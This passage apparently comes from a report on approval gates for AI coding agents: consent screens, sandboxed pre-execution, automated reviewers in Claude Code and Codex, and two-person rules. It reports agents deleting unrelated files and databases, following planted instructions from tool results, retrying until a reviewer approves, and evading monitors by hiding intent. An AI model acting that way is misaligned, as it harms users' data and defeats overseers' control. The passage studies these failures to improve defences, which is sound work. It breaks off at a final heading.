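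*«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов* (Antipov, 2026) relays the developer's explanation. An existing script couldn't update the mirror in place, so the agent wrote its own script to delete the old copy. The mirror contained 614 Windows directory junctions, which look like ordinary folders but lead to folders elsewhere on the disk. The script followed the junctions and deleted the files in those folders. Its log recorded 55,550 deletions, of which only 7,332 were in the old mirror. The project's Git history was also damaged, and the developer had no current remote copy. Git could still list thousands of file names but no longer had the files' contents.

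A prompt that showed only the command would have helped little here, because deleting the old mirror was a reasonable step in the task. The user needed to know that 87% of the files were outside the mirror, in the environment the agent was supposed to leave alone. To show this, a harness has to trace every path to its real location, because a preview that treated the junctions as ordinary folders would have listed the live files as part of the mirror.

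### A permitted file sent to a permitted person

A prompt can also describe an action accurately but leave out what is wrong with it. In an example from *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor "summary totals only". A vendor's note contains planted instructions, and the agent follows them by filling a file called `report.csv` with raw, unsummarized rows from the invoices. It then requests permission to email that file to the auditor.

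The user has allowed the agent to send email, the auditor is an approved recipient and the file name is unremarkable. The email is forbidden only because of how the agent made the attachment several steps earlier. Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative authorization failure. Waghmare and Sufi's session guard wouldn't flag the email, because the guard exempts approved destinations.

Their remedy is the Cumulative Consent Ledger, an approval screen based on four principles.

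| Principle | What the user sees in the invoice example |
|---|---|
| Restate the user's intent | The original restriction, word for word |
| Bind the review to the exact action | The actual tool, file and recipient, with a new check if any of them changes after the review |
| Compose the consequence | One statement that the attachment contains data from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor |
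| Keep every claim checkable | Links to the recorded steps behind that statement, with any gaps in the record marked |

The screen doesn't label the email a violation. It puts the restriction and the consequence together and leaves the user to compare them.

### A record that doesn't depend on the agent

These facts must come from outside the agent, since it may have followed planted instructions or misunderstood its own work. In the ledger, a separate recorder logs each tool call with its real arguments and observed effects. A tracker then uses the log to work out each file's lineage, the sources its data may have come from.

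Let *L*(*z*) be the set of sources for file *z*. If the agent writes a new file *z*′ from inputs *z*₁ to *z*ₖ, the tracker makes sure that:

*L*(*z*′) ⊇ *L*(*z*₁) ∪ *L*(*z*₂) ∪ … ∪ *L*(*z*ₖ)

The new file inherits every source of every input, even if the agent used only one of them. `report.csv` therefore stays linked to the raw invoices however many times the agent copies or renames it.

In the invoice case, lineage alone can't show whether the agent violated the user's restriction, because a correct file of totals also comes from the raw rows. The monitor therefore checks how the agent produced the file against the restriction. It returns "allowed", "violation" or, if the record is incomplete, "unknown".

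Hossain and colleagues tested the monitor on 120 actions that broke a user's restriction. It detected 107 (89.2%), missed seven and returned "unknown" for six. It also raised false alarms on five of 120 harmless actions. It detected 86.2% of cumulative violations, but this fell to 60.0% without the lineage links and to 63.8% when part of the event log was missing. A harness that can't observe what happens inside shell scripts would have similar gaps.

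The monitor can also block actions without requesting confirmation. In tests with planted instructions, blocking both violations and unknowns reduced the number of runs with an unauthorized effect from 52 to 6 out of 120 for one small model, and from 58 to 7 for another. Each model also completed four fewer of its 120 harmless tasks.

### How the extra information affected decisions

To test the screen, Hossain and colleagues recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and divided them among four interfaces. Each person decided on 12 requests, half of which broke the user's restrictions, for a total of 960 decisions. The ledger contained the same facts as the full log, but the log listed them in chronological order.

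| Interface | Unsafe requests approved | Good requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact tool arguments added | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| User's restriction and full log added | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| Consent ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Unsafe approvals were 30.8 percentage points lower with the ledger than with the plain prompt. Adding information accounted for 22.5 of those points, and organizing it accounted for the other 8.3. After statistical adjustment, the estimated reduction from organization was 7.9 points, with a 95% interval from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. The ledger may therefore be no better than the log at preventing unsafe approvals, although people decided about five seconds faster with it.

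The ledger made no difference for violations that depended on a chain of several steps. People approved seven of 30 with either interface. A single sentence may be too short to explain a file that has passed through several others, and Hossain and colleagues suggest adding a small diagram or a step-by-step derivation.

Compared with the plain prompt, the ledger improved decisions but doubled the time each one took and raised the share of good requests that people refused from 8.3% to 14.2%. Those refusals matter more in ordinary use, where unsafe requests are much rarer than in the study. If 10 of every 1,000 requests were unsafe and the same rates applied, the ledger would stop about three more unsafe actions than the plain prompt and block about 58 more good ones. The rates would probably change, because people who rarely see a bad request become habituated. Still, the calculation is a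 reason to reserve such a detailed screen for actions that could do serious, lasting damage.

Hossain and colleagues also assumed that every consequence statement was correct. They recommend testing next whether a confident but wrong statement could mislead people more than a plain log would.

### Running the command before deciding

Lineage shows where data came from, but the harness also needs a way to find out what a new command will do. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difficulty with `make clean && make`, a common way to remove old build files and rebuild a program. The instructions for `make clean` are in a separate file, the Makefile, so the same command deletes only the build folder in one project but deletes the source code and Git history in another.

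Their system, Caper, runs the command first and asks for approval afterwards:

1. Caper takes a snapshot of the container, the isolated environment in which the agent works.
2. It runs the command there with the network disconnected, while recording file changes, attempted connections and reads of protected files such as passwords. The agent doesn't see the output yet.
3. It reduces the record to a short report and sends it to an approver.
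4. If the approver allows the command, Caper keeps the result and gives the output to the agent. If not, it restores the snapshot and gives the agent the reason.

The report can't go out of date the way a dry run can, because Caper keeps the result the approver examined instead of running the command again.

Wu and colleagues used a language model as the approver in their experiments. They built 102 tasks in which a tool did what the user wanted but also deleted or overwrote an unrelated file, and paired each with a harmless version that had the same request and command. They then varied what the approver received in addition to the command and the conversation.

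| Extra information | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| A model's prediction of the effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| Effects observed by running the command | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Without an approver, 71.6% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm. A prediction prevented at least as much harm as observation did, but it left the approver suspicious of most harmless commands. Observation helped mainly by letting harmless commands through.

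When Wu and colleagues removed the comparison of old and new text from the report, the share of dangerous tasks that ended in harm rose from 7.8% to 13.7%. Nearly all of the increase came from overwritten files, because a report that a file changed doesn't show that its contents are gone.

In one task, a user asked for a database migration with `make migrate`, which also dropped three tables. Claude Code's auto mode allowed the command. Caper's report showed the database file shrinking from 32 KB to 20 KB, and its approver blocked the command. The agent then backed up the database and ran only the migration script, which left the tables intact. To make a good decision, a person would need more detail than the file size, such as the names of the missing tables and the number of rows in each.

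Wu and colleagues tested Caper on 682 tasks from SABER, an existing benchmark. With Caper, 6.7% of runs ended in harm, compared with 19.7% without approval and 14.8% for the best of six existing systems. The researchers had corrected errors in the benchmark's scoring, but Caper also came first under the original scoring. The agent completed fewer tasks safely with Caper (48.6%) than without approval (57.4%), partly because more runs ended in a refusal or a question to the user.

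Caper's median report on SABER was 0.9 KB, short enough to read quickly, compared with 62.5 KB for the full record. The sandbox added about half a second to each allowed command. But Wu and colleagues didn't test the reports on people. A single run can also miss behaviour that depends on the time or the surroundings.

Rolling back the container also can't reverse anything outside it, so Caper disconnects the network. For the web request that deleted PocketOS's database, the report would have shown an attempted connection to Railway but not the loss of a volume. For remote services, the harness has to get the likely effect from the service itself.

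### Limiting "always allow" to a stated boundary

A confirmation request should also show how far an approval extends. Many agents offer to "always allow" an MCP tool, which approves every later use of the tool. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who permanently allows a file-search tool so that an agent can find prices in a sales folder. The same permission later lets the agent search the user's entire home folder without asking.

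The ConLeash system describes each call by four properties, which together form a boundary: where the data comes from, where it goes, whether it is sensitive, and what the call does, such as reading, writing or deleting. Once the user has approved a boundary, a new call runs without a prompt if none of its four properties is broader than the corresponding property in that boundary.

In the example, the user can allow searches in the current file only or anywhere in the sales folder. If the user chooses the folder, further searches there run without a prompt. The agent needs a new decision to search the home folder because the source is broader, to delete a sales file because the effect is different, and to email one because the destination is different. The options for email limit both the attachments and the recipients. Users can also set rules that later approvals cannot override, such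 as never sending files from outside the project to external recipients.

Li and colleagues tested ConLeash with 16 people, who each used it for some tasks and an ordinary prompt for others. Participants chose "always allow" in 46.3% of decisions with ConLeash, which limits that permission to a boundary, and in 13.3% with the ordinary prompt, which extends it to the whole tool. ConLeash let 41.9% of calls run because they fell within a boundary the participant had already approved. Fifteen of the 16 participants preferred ConLeash.

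These figures measure how people granted permission, not how much harm their choices prevented. Before the study, 13 of the 16 said they used "always allow" simply to get rid of prompts. A narrow boundary makes that habit less dangerous, but a user in a hurry can still pick the widest one offered.

Li and colleagues also replayed 50 real sessions from six developers. ConLeash flagged 278 of the 291 calls that crossed an earlier boundary, including one in which an agent working on one project deleted a folder in another. An ordinary "always allow" would have flagged none of them. But the researchers labelled the crossings using ConLeash's own definition of a boundary, and some of those calls may have been what the developers wanted.

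ConLeash relies on a language model to translate each call into the four properties, so a translation error can produce a wrong boundary. It also can't express a time limit such as "allow for today". A prompt for an irreversible deletion shouldn't offer lasting approval, because the next deletion will destroy something else.

### A prompt for deleting a database volume

Commercial agents have adopted little of this work. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) compared 21 proposed permission systems with five commercial agents and found sizable gaps in transparency and user control.

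The following invented example resembles the PocketOS deletion. An agent is fixing a login error in a staging environment and proposes to delete a volume. A typical prompt might look like this:

```
Allow this command?

curl -X POST "$HOST_API" -d '{"action":"deleteVolume","id":"vol-7f3a"}'

Description: Reset storage to fix credential mismatch

[Allow once]   [Always allow curl]   [Deny]
```

The command is accurate, but the user can't tell which database it would delete. The agent wrote the description, which contains the agent's mistake. A better prompt would replace both with facts the harness has looked up.

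| Part | What the user sees | Where the harness gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Target | `bookings-db`, a **production** database, last changed 20 seconds ago | The database host, using the volume's ID |
| Effect | Deletes 38 GB of live data and all 14 backups stored in the volume | The host's records |
| Reversibility | You can't restore this data. The newest copy elsewhere is 91 days old. | The host's list of recovery options |
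| Your instruction | "Fix the login error in staging. Don't change production." | The user's message, word for word |
| Earlier steps | The agent is using an access token it found in a file unrelated to this task | The log of tool calls |
| Missing evidence | The host hasn't confirmed whether it keeps another copy | The harness's list of unfinished checks |
| Choices | Refuse, refuse with a comment, or type `bookings-db` to delete. If you don't answer, the volume stays. | Fixed in the harness |

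Even a user who doesn't know what `curl` does can see that the target contradicts the instruction. The reversibility line covers only what the user can restore without the host's help. The missing evidence has its own line so that the user doesn't mistake an unfinished check for a passed one.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends several similar elements, including a plain summary, a colour to indicate reversibility and a clear statement of what happens if nobody answers. It also suggests a panel with the agent's reasons for the action. The reasons could help the user write a useful refusal, but the harness should label them as the agent's account and keep them separate from the facts the harness has checked.

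The harness should save the prompt with the decision, because practitioners in Salerno and colleagues' study also wanted to work out afterwards what had happened. It must also make sure the action it runs is the one the user saw, for example by building the request from trusted data and signing it.

If the user does want to delete the volume, the harness could first offer to copy the data elsewhere, much as the agent in Wu and colleagues' migration task made a backup after the refusal. With a tested copy, the reversibility line could give a restore time instead of a warning. But customers still couldn't make bookings until someone restored the database, so in this example the user should refuse even if a copy exists.

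## Automated reviewers that approve in the user's place

A confirmation request with all the right facts still takes time to read, about half a minute per decision with the consent ledger. Claude Code (in auto mode) and Codex (with Auto-review) can send these decisions to an automated reviewer, a separate model that approves or refuses a call so the user can do something else.

### Auto mode, step by step

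Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, includes an example adapted from the company's incident log. A user asked the agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old parallel versions of a codebase. The agent listed the branches on the shared server, selected those that matched a pattern and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

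In auto mode, such a task would go as follows:

1. The harness applies the user's own rules, which can allow or refuse a call or require a prompt.
2. If no rule settles the matter, calls that only read, such as listing the branches, run without review. So do edits to files in the project folder, apart from a list of protected paths.
3. Almost everything else goes to the reviewer, including the deletion. In the first stage, the reviewer gives a one-word answer, yes to block or no to allow, under instructions to block if in doubt. If the answer is no, the call runs at once.
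4. If the answer is yes, the reviewer examines the same material again and reasons through it before deciding. Here it should refuse, because the request was vague and the deletion is destructive.

The second stage is slower, but it runs only on calls the first stage flags. The two stages differ only in their final instruction, so the system can reuse most of the first stage's processing.

Anthropic lets project edits skip review because users can inspect them through version control, but this works only for files that Git tracks. A user's narrow allow rules also take effect before the reviewer does, so a command with a destructive argument that the rule's author didn't anticipate can run without review. Anthropic documents a setting that suspends the allow rules for shell commands so that the reviewer checks them, which adds a short wait for each command.

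### Why the reviewer doesn't read the agent's explanations

The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The harness removes the agent's prose because the agent could talk the reviewer into a bad decision, for example by claiming that it created the thing it wants to delete. The harness also removes the results of tool calls because planted instructions usually enter a session through them.

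Anthropic tried two other sets of inputs for the reviewer. It did worse on a test set of real overreach when it also received the agent's prose and the tool results. With only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked actions the user had plainly asked for.

Removing the tool results also removes information the reviewer may need. If the agent tries to cancel a job called `abc123`, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent found that name in a list or made it up. The reviewer can read a script that the agent wrote in an earlier tool call, but it may have only the name of a script that was already in the project.

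Wu and colleagues measured how much this matters using their tasks in which a project's own tools did hidden damage. Under auto mode, 62.7% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, compared with 71.6% when the same agent ran without approval. When they replaced auto mode's reviewer with Caper, which bases its decision on what the command did, the figure fell to 6.9%. Both reviewers ran on OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, so the test doesn't measure the model that Anthropic uses, though a better model would still have lacked the same information.

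Anthropic has since given the reviewer more facts that don't depend on the agent's account. Before a command that could discard uncommitted work, the harness runs `git status` and shows the reviewer whether there is any. Before a push, Anthropic also checks whether the destination is public, private or trusted. The reviewer now reads the project's instruction file too, so a line such as "never force push" guides both the agent and the reviewer.

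### Fewer false alarms, more misses

In March 2026, Anthropic published error rates for the first stage alone and for both stages together.

| | Harmless calls blocked (10,000 real calls) | Real overreach missed (52 actions) | Synthetic data leaks missed (1,000 attempts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage can only clear calls that the first stage flagged, so adding it can reduce false alarms but can also increase misses. The first stage alone would wrongly refuse about one in 12 harmless calls, which would make long tasks tedious. With both stages, the rate is about one in 250.

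The 17% is uncertain because it represents only about nine missed actions out of 52, which gives a standard 95% interval of roughly 9% to 30%. The sample also excludes overreach that nobody noticed, because the 52 actions came from sessions in which an Anthropic employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards.

Even so, a reviewer with this miss rate would catch a much larger share of problems than the testers in Anthropic's later experiment. In the earlier customer table example, it would cut the expected loss to $34, compared with $172.80 for a person who caught problems at the testers' rate.

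### Mistaking a remark for consent

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the action as dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, when a user said "clean up the PR", meaning a pull request, the reviewer treated this as permission for a force-push, which can overwrite the shared history of a codebase. In other cases, it treated the user's approval of a similar action earlier in the session as covering the new one. Anthropic tried rewording the reviewer's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

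Users rarely list every step they are willing to accept, so a reviewer that requires exact permission will block work they wanted. A reviewer that infers the missing permissions will sometimes get them wrong.

Anthropic now documents an order of precedence for these decisions:

- Hard rules block an action whatever the user has said. The built-in one covers sending private data to outsiders.
- Soft rules block destructive actions such as force-pushes, unless an exception applies or the user has explicitly asked for the action.
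- A request counts as explicit only if it directly and specifically describes what the agent is about to do. "Force-push this branch" qualifies, but "clean up the repo" doesn't.

An approval normally covers one action, so a second force-push needs its own approval. These rules are much stricter than the decisions Anthropic identified as errors in March. But the reviewer is a language model that receives the rules as part of its instructions, so it can still misapply them.

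Users can also set limits in conversation. If a user writes "wait until I review before deploying", the reviewer should block deployments until the user lifts the restriction, even if the agent decides that the review has happened. However, the reviewer checks the conversation for the limit each time, and Anthropic warns that the limit can be lost if compaction removes the message, as may have happened to Yue's instruction. Compaction doesn't remove deny rules.

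*Ajar* (2026), a study of defences that restrict what agents may do, shows how much auto mode's decisions depend on the user's messages. In one scenario, an agent had to update a rent. The researchers put particular calls in the system prompt to get the agent to propose them. Auto mode allowed the correct call and refused both of the wrong variants that the agent proposed. When the researchers put the same instruction in the user's message instead, auto mode allowed every call they presented. This is largely by design, since a direct request counts as consent, but it means that auto mode offers little protection when the user asks for the wrong thing.

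The same principle causes trouble when one agent delegates work to another. The second agent receives its task where a user's message would be, so anything in the task looks authorized. Auto mode therefore reviews the task before the second agent starts, while it is still clear that an agent chose it. Auto mode then reviews the second agent's calls as usual and checks the agent's work again at the end. If this final check finds a problem, auto mode adds a warning to the report to the first agent.

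### An independent test with ambiguous requests

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests auto mode where it is most likely to misjudge consent. Its benchmark, AmPermBench, has 128 requests for DevOps work (running and maintaining software systems). Each request makes the user's goal clear but leaves open which targets the agent may touch, how far the effects may spread or how much risk is acceptable. The agents took 253 actions that changed something, and the researchers compared auto mode's decision on each with their own record of what the user had authorized.

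Auto mode let through 81.0% of the actions that went beyond the user's authorization (95% interval 73.8% to 87.4%), partly because 93 of the 253 actions (36.8%) were edits to project files, which the reviewer never received. When the usual command for a job was unavailable, agents often edited the system's state files directly and got the same effect. In tasks to clean up old files and other leftovers, auto mode missed 92.9% of the unauthorized actions.

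The results for the 160 actions that did reach the reviewer are more worrying. It blocked 29.7% of the unauthorized actions and 31.9% of the authorized ones, so for these actions a refusal was almost no indication of whether the user had given authorization.

Ji and colleagues deliberately used ambiguous requests, and they point out that their result doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%, which came from ordinary work. People can also disagree about the right answer to an ambiguous request. The study was submitted in early April 2026, less than two weeks after auto mode's launch, so it doesn't cover later changes to the reviewer. But edits to most project files still skip review, and real users do write vague requests, so a user who can't say exactly what should be deleted shouldn't expect the reviewer to work it out.

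### Codex Auto-review

Codex uses its reviewer more sparingly, only when the agent asks to cross the sandbox boundary. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, such requests include running a command outside the sandbox, reaching a blocked network address, editing a file outside the permitted folders, opening a new website and calling an MCP tool that needs approval. The reviewer decides in the user's place but doesn't widen the sandbox.

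The Codex reviewer receives more of the session than Claude Code's does. Along with the user's messages and the relevant tool calls, it gets the results of those calls and the updates that the agent showed the user, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. It can also do its own read-only lookups, though OpenAI says it rarely does.

With this material, the reviewer could check that job `abc123` appeared in a list the agent had retrieved. But it also reads the agent's account of its actions and any instructions planted in the tool results. Anthropic's test favoured leaving out both the agent's account and the tool results, though this may not carry over to Codex because the test used Anthropic's own model and instructions.

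Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, illustrate the effect on interruptions with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use:

| What happened | Actions |
|---|---|
| Ran inside the sandbox, without review | 9,280 |
| Went to the reviewer | 720 |
| Approved by the reviewer | 713 |
| Refused, after which the agent continued in a safer way | 4 |
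| Refused, after which the agent stopped to ask the user | 3 |

Auto-review interrupted the user for only three of the 720 requests that would have interrupted them under manual approval, a 240-fold reduction. OpenAI says the reduction is usually roughly 200-fold and that the proportions depend on the task and the sandbox settings.

The illustration doesn't show how many of the 713 approvals were mistakes or how many of the 9,280 unreviewed actions did damage inside the sandbox. Wu and colleagues left Auto-review out of their comparison because it would never have reviewed most of the harmful actions in their tests, which happened inside the workspace.

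Trębacz and colleagues measured false alarms on requests that OpenAI's staff had approved by hand. The automated reviewer approved 99.1% of these requests. The other 0.9% may include some correct refusals, because a person who had stopped reading prompts could have approved a bad request.

OpenAI measured misses on synthetic cases because dangerous actions were rare in its traffic. The reviewer refused 90.3% of the cases of overreach, which involved unintended data transfers, weakened security and irreversible operations. It missed the other 9.7%. Anthropic's auto mode missed 17%, but the two figures don't show which reviewer is better, because Anthropic's came from 52 real actions and OpenAI's from synthetic cases.

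The reviewer also refused 99.3% of actions that resulted from planted instructions, but this figure covers only three kinds of attack. When Trębacz and colleagues included others, such as destructive deletions and tampering with data, the rate fell to 90.2%. They explain that most of the missed cases weren't serious enough to refuse, and that OpenAI's researchers often agreed with the reviewer. The lower figure is still more relevant to irreversible actions because it includes deletions.

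### What happens after a refusal

When an automated reviewer refuses a call, the agent normally keeps working. Both companies give the agent a reason for the refusal and instruct it to find a safer way to do the work without getting around the refusal. A wrong refusal then leads to a single retry instead of a stalled task, which lowers *B*, the harm from blocking a good action, in the rule for when a prompt is worthwhile. At OpenAI, the agent found an acceptable alternative after more than half of refusals.

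An agent may keep trying for a forbidden result until the reviewer approves one of its attempts. If each attempt had an independent 17% chance of passing, at least one of ten would pass about 84% of the time, compared with 43% if the harness stopped the agent after three. Real attempts aren't independent, because the reviewer reads the same user messages each time, but the calculation shows why both systems count refusals.

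| | Claude Code auto mode | Codex Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent receives | Usually the name of the rule that the call broke | The reviewer's reasons |
| Limit on refusals | 3 in a row, or 20 in a session | 3 in a row, or 10 of the last 50 reviews in a turn |
| What happens at the limit | Permission prompts return, and auto mode resumes when the user approves the action | Codex ends the turn with a warning |
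| If the reviewer gives no answer | The harness refuses the call | The agent learns that the review timed out, which doesn't prove that the action is unsafe |

A user who disagrees with a refusal can approve the action for a retry in either system, and in Codex this works only once.

At first, an unattended Claude Code run ended when it reached the limit, because there was nobody to ask. Anthropic has since changed this so that the harness still refuses the blocked action but the agent keeps working. This suits an overnight job, where one misunderstanding about a server name shouldn't waste eight hours. But it also removes the cap on attempts in runs that nobody is watching. An operator who wants a hard stop would have to build one, for example with a hook (a small program that Claude Code can run after each refusal) that counts refusals and ends the run.

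### Auto mode in real use

The best evidence on ordinary work is the comparison of flagged sessions, in which 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested. Anthropic used only accounts that had agreed to data use. A model scored the actions in each session from 0 to 10 on how severe the harm was and, separately, on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. On the severity scale, 0 was a reversible change to a local scratch file, 7 was damage such as deleting rows from a production database, and 10 was irreversible harm to a whole company.

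Serious harm here means level 7 or above. Auto mode also did better at every other level of severity that Anthropic tested.

These percentages cover only flagged sessions, so they don't show how often serious harm happens overall. The comparison also depends on what causes a session to be flagged, which Anthropic doesn't explain. If the reviewer's refusals make a flag more likely, the auto mode group would contain many sessions in which nothing went wrong, and its percentage would look low for that reason alone. Auto mode was also still an opt-in preview at the time, so its users may have been more experienced or done different work.

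It is also unclear how the grading model treated approvals. A user who never mentioned a database migration but read the approval prompt carefully and accepted it has consented. If the model counted such actions as unrequested, the manual group's figure would be too high. These problems may not explain the gap, but the comparison is weaker evidence than a trial that randomly assigned users to a mode.

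Anthropic also commissioned outside tests. Anthropic's changes cut the reviewer's miss rate on Apollo Research's synthetic attacks from 12% to 7%. Trajectory Labs failed in all 720 attempts against auto mode but succeeded in 5.83% of attempts against Auto-review.

### Replacing tired reviewers and careful ones

Both companies argue that a reviewer should be judged against what users actually do. Trębacz and colleagues describe users who turn off the sandbox, allow every command that starts with `python` or approve requests they don't understand. Willison, who often criticizes agent security, accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions.

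Neither company presents its reviewer as a guarantee. In OpenAI's own testing, people and automated tools found ways to mislead Auto-review into approving commands, and Trębacz and colleagues don't expect such systems ever to provide certainty. They add that Auto-review isn't a defence against a model that deliberately hides its intentions, which could make its requests look harmless or do damage inside the sandbox. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully checks every action, and it still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

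The remaining disagreement is about how much to rely on the reviewer. Willison points out that a reviewer that catches 89% of dangerous commands still lets 11% through, and wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's results on planted instructions. Willison prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could do serious harm. Anthropic partly shares this view. In a May 2026 post, it recommends overlapping defences and describes auto mode as a way to compensate where limits on the agent's environment aren't available.

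The evidence favours Willison's order of priorities for irreversible actions. AmPermBench and the tests by Wu and colleagues both found high miss rates when the user's wishes were vague or the damage was hidden in a script, and either could easily happen in ordinary work. A credential that can't delete the production database protects it equally well in both cases. Users can still add ask rules for the few destructive commands an agent needs.

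Auto mode is reaching people who have never used a coding agent. On 22 October 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans the following week. Enterprise administrators would get notice before their organizations switched. The safety data Anthropic published in August covers only Claude Code. An agent that handles email or documents often has no version control to undo its mistakes, and many of those mistakes would be messages that nobody can unsend.

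## Requiring two approvals

At most gates, one mistaken approval is enough to let a harmful action through, whether a person or a model makes the mistake. A two-person rule removes this weakness by requiring two approvers to agree before an action goes ahead. The US military applies such a rule to nuclear weapons, and some laws and security standards apply it to computer systems. The rule helps only if the second approver catches mistakes the first one misses. Studies of simulated flight crews and hospital nurses suggest that this often doesn't happen.

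### Nuclear weapons

The US Air Force's *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013) sets out the Two-Person Concept, an official version of the rule meant to stop a lone person from doing something wrong or unauthorized to a nuclear weapon. Units mark out no-lone zones, where at least two authorized people must be present during any task.

The two people must also be qualified. Each needs a certificate of personal reliability, training in nuclear safety and an assignment to the task, and must be able to "promptly detect an incorrect act or unauthorized procedure". Two people with only interim certificates can't form a team. An unqualified visitor working in the zone needs two qualified escorts.

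The US Air Force counts it as a violation if a lone person has the opportunity to tamper with a weapon. The work requires two people, and either can stop it, since each must step in at once if they see a wrong procedure. The rule allows exceptions in emergencies that immediately threaten people or the weapon's security.

According to *Two-man rule*, a reference page on nuclear weapons policy, the launch keys in American missile silos are too far apart for one person to turn both in the short time allowed. This distance helps enforce the rule that a launch requires two people. A harness can enforce a similar rule by holding a tool call until it has two approvals.

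The US Department of Defense also bars anyone with Sigma 14 access from the teams that can give access to a weapon. Sigma 14 covers sensitive information about how someone might defeat a weapon's safeguards. By the same logic, a person who can reconfigure an agent's gate shouldn't be one of its two approvers.

### Two keys in computer security

In their 1975 paper *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder made the idea a principle of computer security and called it separation of privilege. If a lock needs two keys and different people, organizations or programs hold them, no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to open it. Their examples are bank safe-deposit boxes and the firing of nuclear weapons.

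This principle requires less of the key holders than the Air Force does. A bank clerk who turns the second key to a safe-deposit box checks the customer's identity but doesn't judge whether the customer should sell the jewellery inside. Requiring two approvals can prevent an agent from acting alone, but an approver has to understand the action to recognise overreach.

*Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue from the US standards agency NIST, lists this rule as dual authorization. Each organization chooses which commands need approval from two authorized people. The guidance, which myctrl.tools' *AC-3(2) Dual Authorization* reproduces, suggests rotating the duty to make collusion harder. It also warns that waiting for two people is risky when public safety depends on an immediate response.

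The catalogue has a separate control for deleting backups. According to myctrl.tools' *CP-9(7) Dual Authorization For Deletion Or Destruction*, it requires two people who can both judge whether the deletion follows the organization's policy. If Railway had enforced such a rule, the PocketOS deletion would have needed two people, because it also deleted the volume's backups. Another control, in *CM-5 Access Restrictions for Change*, requires two qualified people to approve and carry out changes to chosen parts of a system, and holds both accountable.

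Software teams already use a similar check in code review. Platforms such as GitHub can require another person's approval before a change joins the main codebase, and authors can't approve their own changes. But if a developer asks a coding agent for a change and then approves it, the record may show an author and a reviewer even though only one person has considered the change. A team that wants two human judgements should count the developer who assigned the task as an author.

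*Article 14* of the EU's AI Act covers systems that use faces or other biometric data to identify people at a distance. An organization may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. This requirement does not apply to police, migration, border and asylum work where EU or national law considers it disproportionate.

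This requirement will take effect on 2 December 2027, according to the amended law on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The rule doesn't cover a coding agent's deletions.

### How much a second approver adds

Let *m*₁ be the chance that the first approver misses a harmful action, and *m*₂ the chance that the second does. If their misses are independent, the chance that both miss it is:

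*m*₁ × *m*₂

Two approvers who each miss 10% of harmful actions would then let through only 1%. But some actions are hard for anybody to recognise, and two approvers may read the same misleading description. If their misses have a correlation of *ρ*, the chance that both miss the action is:

*m*₁ × *m*₂ + *ρ* × √(*m*₁(1 − *m*₁) × *m*₂(1 − *m*₂))

For two approvers who each miss 10%, the formula gives:

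| Correlation between their misses | Harmful actions that both miss |
|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 1.0% |
| 0.1 | 1.9% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% |
| 1 (always miss the same actions) | 10.0% |

Even a correlation of 0.1 nearly doubles the number of harmful actions that get through.

Anthropic's experiment provides real figures because its 1,053 testers and the automated reviewer judged the same dangerous commands. The numbers in brackets are the counts expected if their judgments were independent.

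| | Reviewer blocked | Reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 (127) | 6 (16) | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 (810) | 110 (100) | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the reviewer and a person would have stopped 943 of the commands, or 89.6%. The reviewer alone stopped 89.0%, so adding a person would have raised the rate by only 0.6 percentage points.

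The reviewer and the testers missed 110 of the same commands, compared with about 100 if their errors had been independent, a correlation of about 0.09. Testers refused 15% of the commands that the reviewer blocked but only 5% of those it allowed. Perhaps the commands that got past the reviewer looked more ordinary to people too. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance if every command was a separate test, but Anthropic doesn't say how many different commands it used.

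The testers' low catch rate matters more here than the correlation between their misses. Even if their misses had been independent, the pair would have stopped only 90.5%. A more attentive person, or one who knew the project, could have caught more.

Some cloud services offer multi-party approval, which holds an operation until enough members of a named team approve it. Suppose a request needs two approvals from a team of five, and each member independently misses 10% of harmful requests. If all five respond and refusals don't block the request, a harmful request gets at least two approvals about 8.1% of the time, compared with 1% if only two people review it. A single refusal should therefore stop the request, at least until somebody has resolved the objection.

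This makes wrong refusals more common. If two approvers each refuse 1% of good actions independently, together they block about 2%.

### Second checks in practice

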